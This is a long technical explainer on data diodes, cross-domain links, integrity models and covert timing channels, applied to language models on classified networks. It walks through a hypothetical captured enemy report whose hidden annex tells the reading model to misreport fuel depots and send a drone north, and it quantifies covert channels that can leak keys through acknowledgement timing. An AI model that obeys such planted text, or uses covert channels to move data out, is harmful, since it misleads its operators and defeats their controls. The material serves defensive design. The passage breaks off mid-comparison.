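# Data diodes and one-way transfer: passing untrusted material to isolated AI models on protected networks

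## The problem: models on protected networks that must read enemy-written text

A data diode is a network link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Militaries and intelligence agencies place these links between ordinary and classified networks so that documents and sensor feeds can enter the classified network but secrets cannot leave over the same link. For a long time, people and conventional programs read the incoming material, but now some of the readers are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Adversaries write much of what an intelligence organisation has to read, and an adversary who expects a model to read a document can tailor the text to the model.

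### Security domains and the links between them

The Australian Signals Directorate, which issues computer security guidance for the Australian government, defines a security domain as one or more systems that operate under a consistent security policy. The policy sets how secret the information is, who may receive it and how they must handle it. An agency's unclassified network and its Secret network are separate domains. Two Secret networks are also separate domains if they belong to different agencies, or if foreign partners may see the contents of only one. Where two domains meet, the more sensitive or trusted one is called the high side and the other is called the low side.

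The simplest way to keep them apart is an air gap, meaning no network connection at all. The Pentagon's classified networks are the standard example. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes SIPRNet, which carries classified material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material, as air-gapped, while the unclassified NIPRNet connects to the internet. In practice, few gaps are complete. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) points out that people need to exchange data with most machines, including isolated ones, and that carrying it on USB drives is cumbersome and insecure. A data diode is a tidier alternative that uses hardware to limit traffic to one direction. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so in software, and an attacker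 who breaks the software can change the rules.

Diodes are usually part of a cross-domain solution, an assured set of links, filters and procedures that joins networks with different levels of trust. It blocks everything by default and passes only items that conform to a policy. The Australian Signals Directorate gives as one example a system that moves publicly available data from an unclassified network into a Secret analysis system. If a language model does the analysis, it must read text that an enemy may have written.

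### One rule for secrets, another for trust

Two old rules of computer security describe what a one-way link achieves. Both assign a level to every subject (a user, program or model) and every object (a file or message), and restrict which subjects may read or write which objects. They differ in what the level measures.

The Bell-LaPadula model is designed to protect secrecy. A subject may read an object only if the subject's security level is at least as high as the object's ("no read up"). It may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's ("no write down"). For example, an analyst with Secret clearance can read an unclassified report but not a Top Secret one. She cannot write to an unclassified file, because she might include Secret information.

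K. J. Biba's model deals with integrity, meaning how far something can be trusted to be correct and free of tampering. Biba published it in a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, and papers on AI agents, such as *SAFE-Mem* (2026), still cite it. Its rules reverse those used to protect secrecy. A subject may not read objects less trustworthy than itself (no read down) or write to objects more trustworthy than itself (no write up). For example, a program that opens the valves in a chemical plant should not take its settings from a public web form.

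If the classified network is the high side on both scales, the rules and the diode line up like this:

| | Low side → high side | High side → low side |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (secrecy): no read up, no write down | allowed | forbidden |
| Biba (integrity): no read down, no write up | forbidden | allowed |
| Diode that imports data to the high side | possible | impossible |

An importing diode allows and blocks exactly the same flows as Bell-LaPadula, which is the reverse of Biba, so it lets material travel in the direction Biba prohibits. It protects the secrets on the high side but does not establish that incoming material is true, harmless or sent in good faith.

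Reversing the diode protects integrity instead of confidentiality. Story and den Besten note that nuclear power plants use diodes to protect the integrity of their systems, whereas militaries use them to limit what passes between classification levels. A plant that sends its readings out through a diode and accepts nothing back satisfies the Biba model, so outsiders can see how the reactor is running but cannot interfere with it. An intelligence network cannot use this arrangement because its purpose is to take in outside material.

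According to Story and den Besten, Bell-LaPadula implies that if information cannot leave a system, confidentiality holds even when an attacker has compromised that system. Secrecy therefore doesn't depend on the software on the high side, including a language model, being trustworthy.

A document can also be high in secrecy but low in integrity. A captured enemy document may be marked Top Secret because of how an agency obtained it, and still be the least trustworthy file on the network. Moving it to the high side raises its secrecy without improving its integrity.

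Biba's strict rule would ban the import, and nobody could obey that here. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a milder and more useful version, the low-water mark, to AI. Under this rule, a subject may read something less trustworthy than itself, but its own integrity level then drops to match. A model that has read untrusted data becomes untrusted and may no longer authorise an action that requires high integrity. The document may therefore come in, but whatever reads it has to count as low-integrity, however deep inside the classified network it sits, and there has to be a second boundary between that reader and anything that matters.

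### Agents, tools and prompt injection

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* provisionally defines an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for its user. A tool is anything the model can invoke to do more than return a text answer, such as a database query, an email account or a program that accepts flight orders.

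*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of how information moves through agents, describes prompt injection as data that an agent was only meant to read but follows as an instruction. It works because a user's request and the document it concerns reach the model as one body of text, with no reliable mark of which part has authority. In the direct form, the user types the malicious text. In the indirect form, someone plants it in a web page, file or email and waits for a model to retrieve it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email with hidden instructions that make an email agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

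That attack needs three things, which practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. One proposed defence is never to let an agent have all three. An importing diode looks like an unusually firm way to remove the third, but the trifecta describes only data theft. A hijacked agent that sends orders can cause harm even if no data reaches the attacker.

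A common response is to divide the work between two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarises the programmer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model processes untrusted data but has no tools, while a privileged model has the tools but never sees the untrusted data. In Biba's terms, the pattern sorts the models by integrity. On a military network, the quarantined model is the reading model and the privileged model is the acting agent.

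### Models on classified networks in 2026

On 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that it was bringing commercial AI onto its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that are to deploy their systems for "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 covers Secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Neither text gives a date for deployment, and some of the companies were still settling terms.

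Commercial models were already on those networks. Anthropic's Claude ran there as part of the toolkit Palantir built for Maven, the department's flagship AI project, which finds and identifies objects in imagery and video. After a dispute over which uses Anthropic would permit, the department began replacing Claude. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September 2026, and that the Maven work had moved months before (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster.

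GenAI.mil, the department's best-known AI service, is by contrast cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The War Department counted over 1.3 million users in the first five months, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports the higher figure for July. The department also claims that users have deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the platform, but many of these may be closer to saved chat set-ups than to software that acts. One official complained to Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, that he could not build agents on it and that it could not work inside his inbox.

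Army Cyber Command is further along with AI agents. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, began with a few roles such as data engineer and has since mapped out a full Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents train in a sandbox before humans let them work on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, says in DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that so far none has strayed, and that the command plans to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents learn. He says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that for now a human is in the loop for all of the work, though the missions he lists include attacking networks as well as defending them.

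A companion effort, Project Griffin, comes closest to letting hostile input trigger automatic action. The Army wants agents that read its network sensor feeds and carry out defensive measures faster than a human operator could. In October it picked Amazon Web Services and the contractor World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Sensor logs are full of strings that intruders choose, such as file names, web requests and email subject lines, so an agent that reads the logs is reading enemy-written text, even if nobody planned for it. One official acknowledges the danger in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), saying, "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

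Agents are also spreading outside cyber defence. In November the head of a Pentagon task force described embedding with Army units to build tools on GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that one agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. None of these public accounts describes how outside documents reach a model on a classified network, or what separates that model from the systems that act on its answers.

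### A captured report

In a hypothetical case, soldiers recover a laptop from an abandoned supply point. It contains a logistics report with fuel deliveries, spare parts for trucks and a table of road movements for the coming week. A technician copies the report to an unclassified collection network. The report then crosses a data diode to the high side and enters an enclave, a separately bounded set of machines with defined links in and out. A reading model inside the enclave has one standing question to answer: where is the enemy storing fuel? Its answer goes to an acting agent that can choose where and when a reconnaissance drone flies.

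The report was written to be captured and to deceive the model that reads it. Its author has never seen the American system, but a press release is enough to suggest that a model will read captured papers. Some of the report's figures falsely show fuel moving to a northern depot, which is empty. A paragraph hidden in an annex also contains instructions for the model to describe the southern depot as abandoned and recommend an urgent flight to the north.

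False figures would mislead a human analyst too, and armies have long planted them. Analysts guard against this by comparing sources and asking who wanted the document found. The buried paragraph is a different kind of threat because a model may follow its instructions, whereas a human would recognise the attack at once.

The drone's route matters even though it carries no weapons. If it flies over the wrong valley, the one it should be watching goes unobserved, and an enemy who can predict its flight path can place air defences beneath it.

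### Three tests for a design

Any arrangement of links, filters and models that handles the captured report has to answer three questions:

1. Can anything leave the enclave for the adversary?
2. Can a hijacked reading model use tools itself?
3. Can the adversary's text shape what the acting agent does?

The Bell-LaPadula model addresses whether information can leave the protected network. A diode is most useful here, because it blocks outbound data on its link even if the AI model is hijacked. But it covers only that link, and information can leave by other routes. The Australian Signals Directorate lists covert channels out of sensitive systems among the threats to a cross-domain connection, and warns that some threats start on the high side, the more sensitive network. An enemy can learn something even from watching a drone's course.

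An AI agent on a network that allows outbound connections can send secrets out. WIRED reported in October 2026 that a contractor's personal Claude agent had run for about two months in a production environment on NIPRNet, and appeared to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. IBTimes UK, which relays the story, adds that there is no public evidence of prompt injection in the case, and that the contractor's employer, Accenture, calls the allegations meritless. The reported path was an ordinary outbound connection, which a machine behind an importing diode would not have had.

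Whether a hijacked reading model can use tools depends on what it is connected to on the high side, where the diode has no effect. Engineers can largely determine this by listing those connections. Restricting them applies Biba's "no write up" rule. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same injection does limited damage in a tightly confined agent and far more in one with broad file access and stored passwords. If the reading model in the example could file flight requests, the annex would be enough to launch the drone.

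The text's influence on the acting agent is the hardest of the three to handle, and it cannot simply be forbidden. If the report had been genuine, the agent should have sent the drone to the fuel, and a system has no reason to read captured documents if they can never affect flights. Applied strictly, the low-water mark would demote the acting agent as soon as it read the reading model's answer, and the agent could no longer task the drone. A working design therefore has to let some information pass from low integrity to high. That information might be a pair of coordinates from a fixed list or a paragraph of free prose, and the adversary can do much more with the prose.

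## How a data diode works

The captured report starts on an unclassified collection network, and the first device between it and the reading model is a diode. Two fibre-optic network devices normally exchange data over a pair of fibres, one for each direction. Each fibre runs from a light source on one device to a light sensor on the other. An engineer can make a diode by connecting only one of the fibres, so that data can travel only one way. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, calls the missing fibre the essential part of the device.

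A complete link from the low side to the high side has five parts:

1. A sending proxy, which is a computer on the low side, accepts files or messages over an ordinary network connection and cuts their contents into packets.
2. An optical transmitter turns the packets into pulses of light.
3. A single fibre carries the light to the high side.
4. An optical receiver turns the light back into electrical signals. It has no working transmitter, so it cannot send light the other way.
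5. A receiving proxy on the high side reassembles the contents, checks them for errors and delivers them.

Builders disable the return direction in different ways. The security company OPSWAT alters the plug-in optical modules of its NetWall diode. According to *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024), the sending modules lack the optics and circuitry to receive, and the receiving modules lack the parts to send. Story and den Besten built a diode from shop-bought equipment and covered the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape. Stevens rules out devices that use the same fibre for both directions.

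Very little of a data diode has to be trustworthy. According to Stevens, an inspector needs to confirm that no fibre runs from the high side's transmit port to the low side's receive port, and that nobody has replaced the high side's sensor with a part that can also emit light.

### Why normal network traffic fails

Ordinary network equipment expects replies at several levels, and none of them can cross a one-way fibre.

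A one-way fibre link can fail before any data moves. Ethernet devices negotiate a connection when plugged in, and a fibre device that detects no incoming light may treat the link as dead. Some converters also follow a standard called Far End Fault, under which a device that stops receiving a signal also stops sending, according to the open-source project *data diode*. Stevens worked around this by adding a third transceiver solely to send a carrier signal to the low-side device. Story and den Besten used a fibre-optic splitter, which sends part of the sender's light to the high side and loops the rest back to the sender's own receive port, so the sender detects its own light and stays on.

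Before a computer sends a packet to another computer on the same network, it normally uses the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) to broadcast a request for the other computer's hardware address, then waits for the reply. The reply cannot come back through a diode, so an administrator enters the address by hand. Alternatively, the sending program can use a broadcast address, which needs no lookup.

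The last obstacle is the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most web, email and file traffic. TCP opens each connection with a three-message handshake. The receiver then acknowledges the data it gets, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. Diode software instead uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends packets without expecting a response. However, many defence applications rely on TCP, and *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks* (Arnold, 2016), a US Army report, warns that these applications would need new code to work across a diode.

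Two proxies can let applications that use TCP send data through a diode, even though no acknowledgements can come back across it. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) describes the process. The sending proxy completes the TCP handshake with the application and returns the acknowledgements itself. It then extracts the content and sends it across the fibre. The receiving proxy opens a new TCP connection to the destination and discards the replies. Engineers call this a protocol break because the original connection ends on the sending side and only its content continues to the other.

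With a protocol break, the application on the low side receives a normal acknowledgement, but this means only that the sending proxy has the file. The file may still fail to arrive, and nobody on the low side would find out through the network.

### Origins in defence research

Stevens traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Fred Cohen on "digital diodes". The optical version came from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), where Stevens and M. Pope reported on a working device in 1995. That device monitored TCP traffic on the low network and copied relevant data to the high one. They also suggested a then untested alternative, which Stevens built for his 1999 report using UDP and off-the-shelf parts.

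His software shows how much a file transfer program has to do when it can't receive replies. Each transfer began with a small packet giving its length, destination and serial number, followed by the data and a packet marking the end. A lock file prevented two programs from sending at once. On the high side, another program scanned the log for gaps in the serial numbers and listed the missing transfers. Someone then had to carry the list to the low side and request the files again, because an electronic reply might have opened a covert channel.

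In a second line of work at DSTO, Mark Anderson was the principal inventor of a 1992 system that let people on secure computers use insecure networks, according to DST Group's *Starlight*. The Tenix Group licensed the technology in 1996 and later formed Tenix Datagate to sell it. Over 4,500 devices were in daily use by October 2002. In the United States, Curt Nilsen of Sandia National Laboratories reached a similar solution through arms control work. He wanted to make unclassified monitoring data available to people on both classified and unclassified systems, so he used a light-emitting diode and a photodetector, according to Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*.

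Later diodes could be very small. Arnold describes an Army device called TACDIS that is essentially a cable. It was meant to connect soldiers' unclassified radios to Secret handheld devices, sending troop positions to the Secret system without letting anything back out.

### Losing packets when nobody can ask for them again

One missing packet can ruin a file sent through a diode, because the receiver has no way to report the loss. On an ordinary connection, the sender would repeat the packet after a brief delay. Designers can make losses rarer or send enough extra data in advance for the receiver to repair the damage.

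The crudest method is to send everything more than once. Suppose a file needs *n* packets, the link loses each packet independently with probability *p*, and the sender transmits *r* copies. A packet is gone for good only if all *r* copies fail, which has probability *p^r*. The file survives if this happens to none of its packets:

P(success) ≈ (1 − p^r)^n

A 1 GB file in 1,400-byte packets takes about 714,000 packets. If the link loses one packet in a million, and each loss is independent, a single copy of the file arrives intact about 49 per cent of the time. If every packet is sent twice, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in a trillion, and the chance that the receiver cannot rebuild the whole file is about one in 1.4 million.

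Sending data twice uses double the bandwidth but makes the transfer much more reliable, as early designers knew. Stevens suggested duplicating data, and a US patent, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, describes a method that sends everything twice and sounds a warning only if both copies contain errors. Arnold cautions that repetition makes failure less likely but doesn't guarantee delivery. The receiving end must also run continuously, since it misses anything that arrives during an outage.

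The formula assumes that losses are independent, but in practice they come in clusters. Suppose the average loss rate is still one in a million, but packets are lost in runs of 50. Losses then occur on far fewer occasions, so a single copy of the 1 GB file arrives intact about 98.6 per cent of the time, much better than the formula predicts. Sending each packet twice in immediate succession lowers this to about 97.2 per cent, because a run of 50 destroys both copies of about 25 packets, and doubling the transmission length doubles the expected number of runs.

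The remedy is to space out the copies. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends a chunk of 100 packets and then repeats the whole chunk, so it can survive the loss of up to 100 packets in a row. This leaves little margin, since the clusters of lost packets they recorded on macOS ran to 80, and the worst transfer among the rare Linux losses they could not explain lost 109.

An erasure code protects against packet loss with less extra traffic than a full second copy. The simplest kind adds one parity packet to a group of data packets. For data packets A, B and C, the sender computes P = A ⊕ B ⊕ C, where ⊕ compares two packets bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If B is lost, the receiver recovers it by computing A ⊕ C ⊕ P. The receiver could use P to recover A or C instead, so the sender doesn't need to know in advance which packet will be lost.

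Stronger codes compute *m* repair packets for every *k* data packets, and any *k* of the *k* + *m* are enough to recover the data. For example, adding 32 repair packets to a group of 128 data packets increases traffic by 25 per cent and lets the receiver recover all the data if any 32 of the 160 packets are lost, but not if 33 are. Clusters of losses can therefore defeat these codes too. The sender can reduce this risk by interleaving several groups, so that a run of losses takes only a few packets from each.

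### What Story and den Besten measured

Story and den Besten tested the splitter with two TP-Link media converters, which join copper network cables to fibre. The parts cost about $70 on Amazon in spring 2025. The researchers used them to connect a pair of Intel mini PCs running Linux, and later a pair of Mac minis, and sent 1 gigabit (125 MB) of random data at a time. For each configuration, they made 10,000 transfers and compared checksums of the data sent and received.

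Story and den Besten found that when two Linux machines were joined directly by fibre, 99.99 per cent of the lost packets had crossed the fibre safely. The receiving computer's operating system holds incoming packets in a buffer until a program collects them. The program was too slow, so the buffer overflowed. Of 18,484 failed transfers, all but eight involved an overflow. Roughly one packet in 50 million was lost for other reasons.

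Most of the useful fixes are therefore in the receiving software. A program should collect packets in one thread and write them out in another, so that writing never holds up collection. A larger buffer also helps. When small packets were sent at full speed, 9.85 per cent of transfers succeeded with Linux's default 213 kB buffer and 99.99 per cent with an 8.4 MB buffer. In a 1998 DSTO experiment cited by Stevens, larger buffers and a higher priority for the receiving process let a diode link use up to 98 per cent of its 10 megabits per second without loss.

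Slowing down the sender, which Stevens also recommends, is less dependable and can make more transfers fail. When the receiver did everything in a single thread, 99.11 per cent of transfers succeeded at 1 gigabit per second but only 32.62 per cent at half that speed.

Story and den Besten compared three existing open-source programs with pydiode. The first, netcat, is a general networking tool with no protection against loss. The other two, UDPcast and lidi (the latter from France's cybersecurity agency), use erasure codes. These are the Linux results, with the fastest fully successful configuration for each program that had one:

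| Program | Protection against loss | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | none | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | 25% repair packets, speed limit | 100% | 3.98 s |
| pydiode | every chunk sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |

If netcat's failures were independent, all eight transfers needed to send 1 GB would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. Even the perfect scores, with no failures in 10,000 attempts, are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would be noticeable on a busy link.

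Erasure codes helped less than they should in theory, because their settings have to match the size of the clusters of lost packets. By default, lidi adds 2 per cent repair data, or about 10 packets for a block of 500, and 99.29 per cent of transfers succeeded with that setting. Failed transfers lost a median of 57 packets, while the few that recovered from a loss had lost a median of 2.5. With 50 per cent repair data, lidi recovered from every loss, including those in 93 transfers with overflows.

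The receiving program sits on the high side and processes whatever arrives, so a bug in it could let an attacker in. Code size is therefore worth comparing as well as speed, since a small program is easier to audit. pydiode has 1,887 lines of its own code and uses only Python's standard library, whereas lidi has 3,592 lines and depends on third-party libraries that add another 887,355. UDPcast has 7,709 lines.

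The experiments show that cheap diode hardware can work reliably in a laboratory, but vendors publish no reliability figures, so it can't be compared with commercial products. The Mac minis' operating system also crashed after 35 to 71 hours of continuous transfer, which would matter in a link that has to run unattended.

Story and den Besten put some commercial diodes at more than $100,000, though their price sources date from 2012 to 2023. The $70 figure excludes the computers at either end, and a commercial buyer also pays for finished proxies, support and certification. Arnold attributes part of the cost to the lack of a common standard, which leaves every vendor with a proprietary design.

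### Simple diodes, filtering diodes and "gateways"

The simplest commercial diodes only pass a signal one way, and the computers around them do almost everything else. BAE Systems describes its device as a one-way fibre-optic repeater, which receives a signal at one port and retransmits it from another. The transfer software runs on servers on each side. Isode, which makes messaging software, notes that some diodes enforce the direction electronically rather than optically, in a configurable chip called an FPGA.

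A protocol filtering diode moves some of the proxies' work into an FPGA. Owl Cyber Defense's *Beyond Basic Isolation* describes a product that filters the network protocol in this chip and also enforces the direction in hardware. According to Owl's *Protocol Filtering Diodes*, the diode passes the payload (the content) and discards the source headers. An attack that depends on a malformed header should therefore fail before it reaches the high side, even if the software there has a flaw. The improvement is real but narrow, because the payload still crosses. Owl also has a commercial interest in persuading customers that simple diodes are no longer enough.

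The term "unidirectional gateway" has no agreed meaning. Arnold and Chan and Zhou all use it as a synonym for a data diode. Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* claims that the term was coined for products that don't meet the certification standards for true diodes and that can be any mixture of hardware and software. But Fernández Otero's security target for OPSWAT's optical diode, written for a formal evaluation, calls the diode a unidirectional security gateway, while OPSWAT's product chart lists security gateways and optical diodes under separate headings.

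Vendors have a financial interest in calling their products data diodes. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* says that US rules require a data diode for connections to what the government calls High Threat Networks. In *Diodes are Diodes and Guards are Guards*, Colin Robbins, a consultant at the British firm Nexor, objects to selling a guard, which checks content against a policy, as a diode. Whatever a product is called, a buyer can ask which part of it physically prevents data from flowing back.

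### What a certificate covers

The best-known certificates follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats it addresses and the conditions under which its claims hold. An independent laboratory then tests the product against that document. Evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a higher level means that the evidence is more rigorous, but not that the product protects against more kinds of attack.

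At EAL7, the evidence includes mathematical proof that the design meets its security objectives. Data diodes are unusually suited to this kind of proof because they do one thing and need little or no software. DST Group reports that in 2005 Starlight's Interactive Link became the first security device to reach EAL7, with proofs that DSTO supplied. NCC Group's *Sophisticated protection against sophisticated attacks* (2023) claims EAL7+ for the Fox DataDiode, and BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* claims the same level for BAE's diode.

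OPSWAT's diode has a lower target, EAL4 with some additions, including vulnerability analysis against highly capable attackers. According to its security target, the evaluation covers the modified optical modules and the programs that send and receive data across the fibre. It excludes the configuration database, the web page and command line administrators use to configure the system, and the connectors that handle email and other protocols on either side. An email connector has to interpret data from outsiders, so the certificate doesn't cover some of the product's most exposed code.

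Fernández Otero also sets out three assumptions: authorised staff will not act maliciously, the equipment will be in a secure building, and the diode will be the only channel between the two networks. If someone connects the networks with a second cable, the certificate remains formally valid, but the claim about isolation no longer holds. The target explicitly excludes any guarantee that data will arrive.

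The security target's argument is weakest on attacks against the receiving network. It lists the threat that someone in the sending network will compromise a machine in the receiving one. Its main answer is that one-way traffic "mitigates the majority of attacks" because most require feedback from the machine under attack. That is plausible for an intruder who explores a network step by step, but whoever wrote the captured report needs no feedback, since the hidden paragraph only has to reach a model that follows it. ST Engineering's security target has a narrower scope that avoids this problem, since the only threat in its rationale is a leak of data from the receiving side.

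*Highly secure, high performance data diode with error-free data transfer*, secunet's 2018 datasheet in NATO's product catalogue, describes SINA One Way, a complete system made up of a diode with a proxy on each side. The system has government approval for networks up to SECRET and NATO SECRET, but secunet specifies that the evaluators examined only the diode and not the proxies, which do all the interpreting of data.

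BAE Systems also says it is on the US baseline of approved cross-domain products, which an office within the National Security Agency maintains. A listing makes a product available for government use, but officials still have to authorise each installation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists diodes, guards and content filters among the technologies in a cross-domain solution, and certifying one part does not certify the whole solution.

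### The captured report crosses the link

Suppose the captured logistics report is a 2 MB file. The technician copies it to the sending proxy, which acknowledges receipt and splits it into about 1,430 packets. The transmitter sends them all twice, and the receiver loses one packet when its buffer briefly overflows. The receiving proxy fills the gap from the second copy, reassembles the file and computes its checksum. The result matches the checksum the sending proxy supplied, so the receiving proxy stores the file for the next stage on the high side.

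A matching checksum shows that the file on the high side is the same as the file that left the low side. If the original contained false fuel figures or a hidden paragraph, the copy does too. Better error correction makes such a file more likely to arrive intact, just as it does for an accurate report.

The link does very well on the first test, which is whether anything can leave the enclave for the adversary. The high side has no light source connected to the low side, so a hijacked reading model could not send any data back along the fibre unless someone had tampered with the equipment. Any other route out of the enclave needs its own protection.

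The link does not help with the other two tests. It cannot stop a hijacked reading model from using tools on the high side, or limit how the text affects the acting agent. Stevens described an older form of this danger in 1999, warning that Word documents could carry macro viruses through a diode. He wrote that such a virus could not leak the high side's secrets but might destroy or manipulate data there. He recommended virus checkers, but these look for executable code, and the paragraph in the annex contains none, only an English sentence recommending a flight to the north.

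## How a reverse flow can reappear around a one-way link

Without feedback from the high side, the technician who sent the captured report could keep sending files over a dead link. Operators therefore ask for delivery receipts, a signal to slow down when the receiver falls behind, copies of the high side's logs, or at least a regular signal that the machines there are running. Each of these sends information from high to low, which creates a back channel, meaning any flow against the direction of a one-way link.

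Even a fixed status message can carry data out of the protected network. Suppose the receiving proxy sends a "still running" message to the low side once a minute. Malicious software that can withhold the message can signal one bit a minute by letting it through for 0 and withholding it for 1. That is 1,440 bits a day, enough for five 256-bit encryption keys.

### Why a plain acknowledgement leaks

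Information can still leak through a filter that lets only acknowledgements out of the high side and strips them of content. *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, describes one way this can happen. A program on the high side acknowledges a packet immediately to signal 0 or after half a second to signal 1, and a partner program on the low side times the replies. This is a covert timing channel, which carries information in the timing of events.

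Ten distinguishable timings a second, carrying one bit each, amount to 864,000 bits or 108 kB a day. That is very slow for stealing documents, but many valuable secrets are short:

| Secret | Size | Time at 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A position within a 100 km square, to the nearest 100 m | 20 bits | 2 seconds |
| A random 12-character password | 79 bits | 8 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 26 seconds |
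| A 2 MB document | 16 million bits | 18.5 days |

Ogurtsov and colleagues leaked data through a real gateway at about 33 bits a second, or 356 kB a day. Acknowledgements came roughly every 3 milliseconds, but each carried only about a tenth of a bit. TCP often acknowledges several packets together, which hid about three-quarters of the deliberate delays.

A faster, cleaner link leaks far more. Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, give the example of a high-side program that can make each acknowledgement take either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Let N(k) be the number of different messages that last exactly k milliseconds. Each ends in a 1 ms or a 2 ms signal, so:

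N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2)

The number of possible messages follows the Fibonacci rule, growing by a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, 0.69 bits per millisecond, which is enough to send a 256-bit key in under 0.4 seconds.

A receipt that reports success or failure also leaks information through its content. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyses a database in which a low-side update succeeds only if every high-side copy accepts it. A high-side program can signal 1 by rejecting the update. Adding random rejections would blur the signal but also slow legitimate updates. With 15 users who each reject 10 per cent of updates at random, their formula gives an average of almost five attempts per successful update.

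### The Pump

Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed a device called the Pump to return acknowledgements while limiting what their timing reveals. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, place it between the two networks, where it works as follows:

1. A low-side program sends the Pump a message and keeps a copy.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer that holds up to *n* messages.
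3. After a random delay, the Pump acknowledges the message. The low-side program deletes its copy and sends the next one.
4. Separately, the Pump forwards the stored message to the high side and waits for an acknowledgement. It then deletes its own copy.
5. The Pump averages the high side's last *m* response times and uses the result to set the average delay in step 3.

The buffer provides much of the Pump's protection because, while it has room, the Pump can acknowledge a message without waiting for the high side. But a malicious high-side program can stop accepting messages until the buffer fills. The Pump then can't store another message until the high side takes one, so the program controls when the Pump sends the next acknowledgement. A buffer alone therefore leaks information once someone fills it, which is how the 33-bit leak arose.

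The moving average makes the buffer hard to fill. If the high side slows down, the Pump soon acknowledges messages more slowly too, and the low side sends fewer of them. Kang and Moskowitz aim to keep the average wait on the low side about equal to the high side's average response time. A shorter wait would fill the buffer, and a longer one would leave the link idle. They therefore set the random delay's average to:

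average added delay = high side's moving average − fixed overhead − expected wait for buffer space

The delays follow an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are increasingly rare but have no upper limit. A distribution with a maximum would be unsafe, because the high-side program could signal with a delay longer than any the Pump would add at random.

Suppose the average covers 100 responses of 10 ms each, and a malicious program delays one response to 110 ms. The average rises only to 11 ms, so, ignoring overheads, the low-side partner sees random delays that average 11 ms instead of 10. It would need about 1,200 acknowledgements to tell those averages apart with a 5 per cent error rate, but the slow response drops out of the average after 100.

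Kang and Moskowitz calculate that a buffer holding *n* messages cuts the worst-case leak to less than 1/*n* of an ordinary link's, provided the average covers at least *n* messages. If the fixed overhead is 1 ms and the buffer holds 100 messages, the upper limit falls from 1,000 bits a second to 10. At that rate, as the table above shows, a key can still leak in 26 seconds.

Some leakage is unavoidable because the Pump is meant to signal to the low side how fast the high side is working. A program that slows the high side for long enough will change the average, and its partner on the low side will eventually detect the change. Acknowledging at fixed intervals would remove this signal, but Kang and colleagues point out that the interval would have to suit the slowest case, so the link would always be slow.

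Ogurtsov and colleagues object that the original analysis covers only three ways of exploiting the Pump and does not establish the total leak. For the third, in which the attacker varies the average itself, Kang and Moskowitz state their limit as a judgement, without a full analysis. In a test with a deliberately short average of 30 packets, Ogurtsov and colleagues spread each secret bit over about 100 packets, and the signal was easy to see.

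Their alternative, the Quantized Pump, lets an administrator set the leak rate to an exact value. They compare it with the original Pump, an ordinary store-and-forward gateway and a buffered link without acknowledgements, which they call the Upwards Channel:

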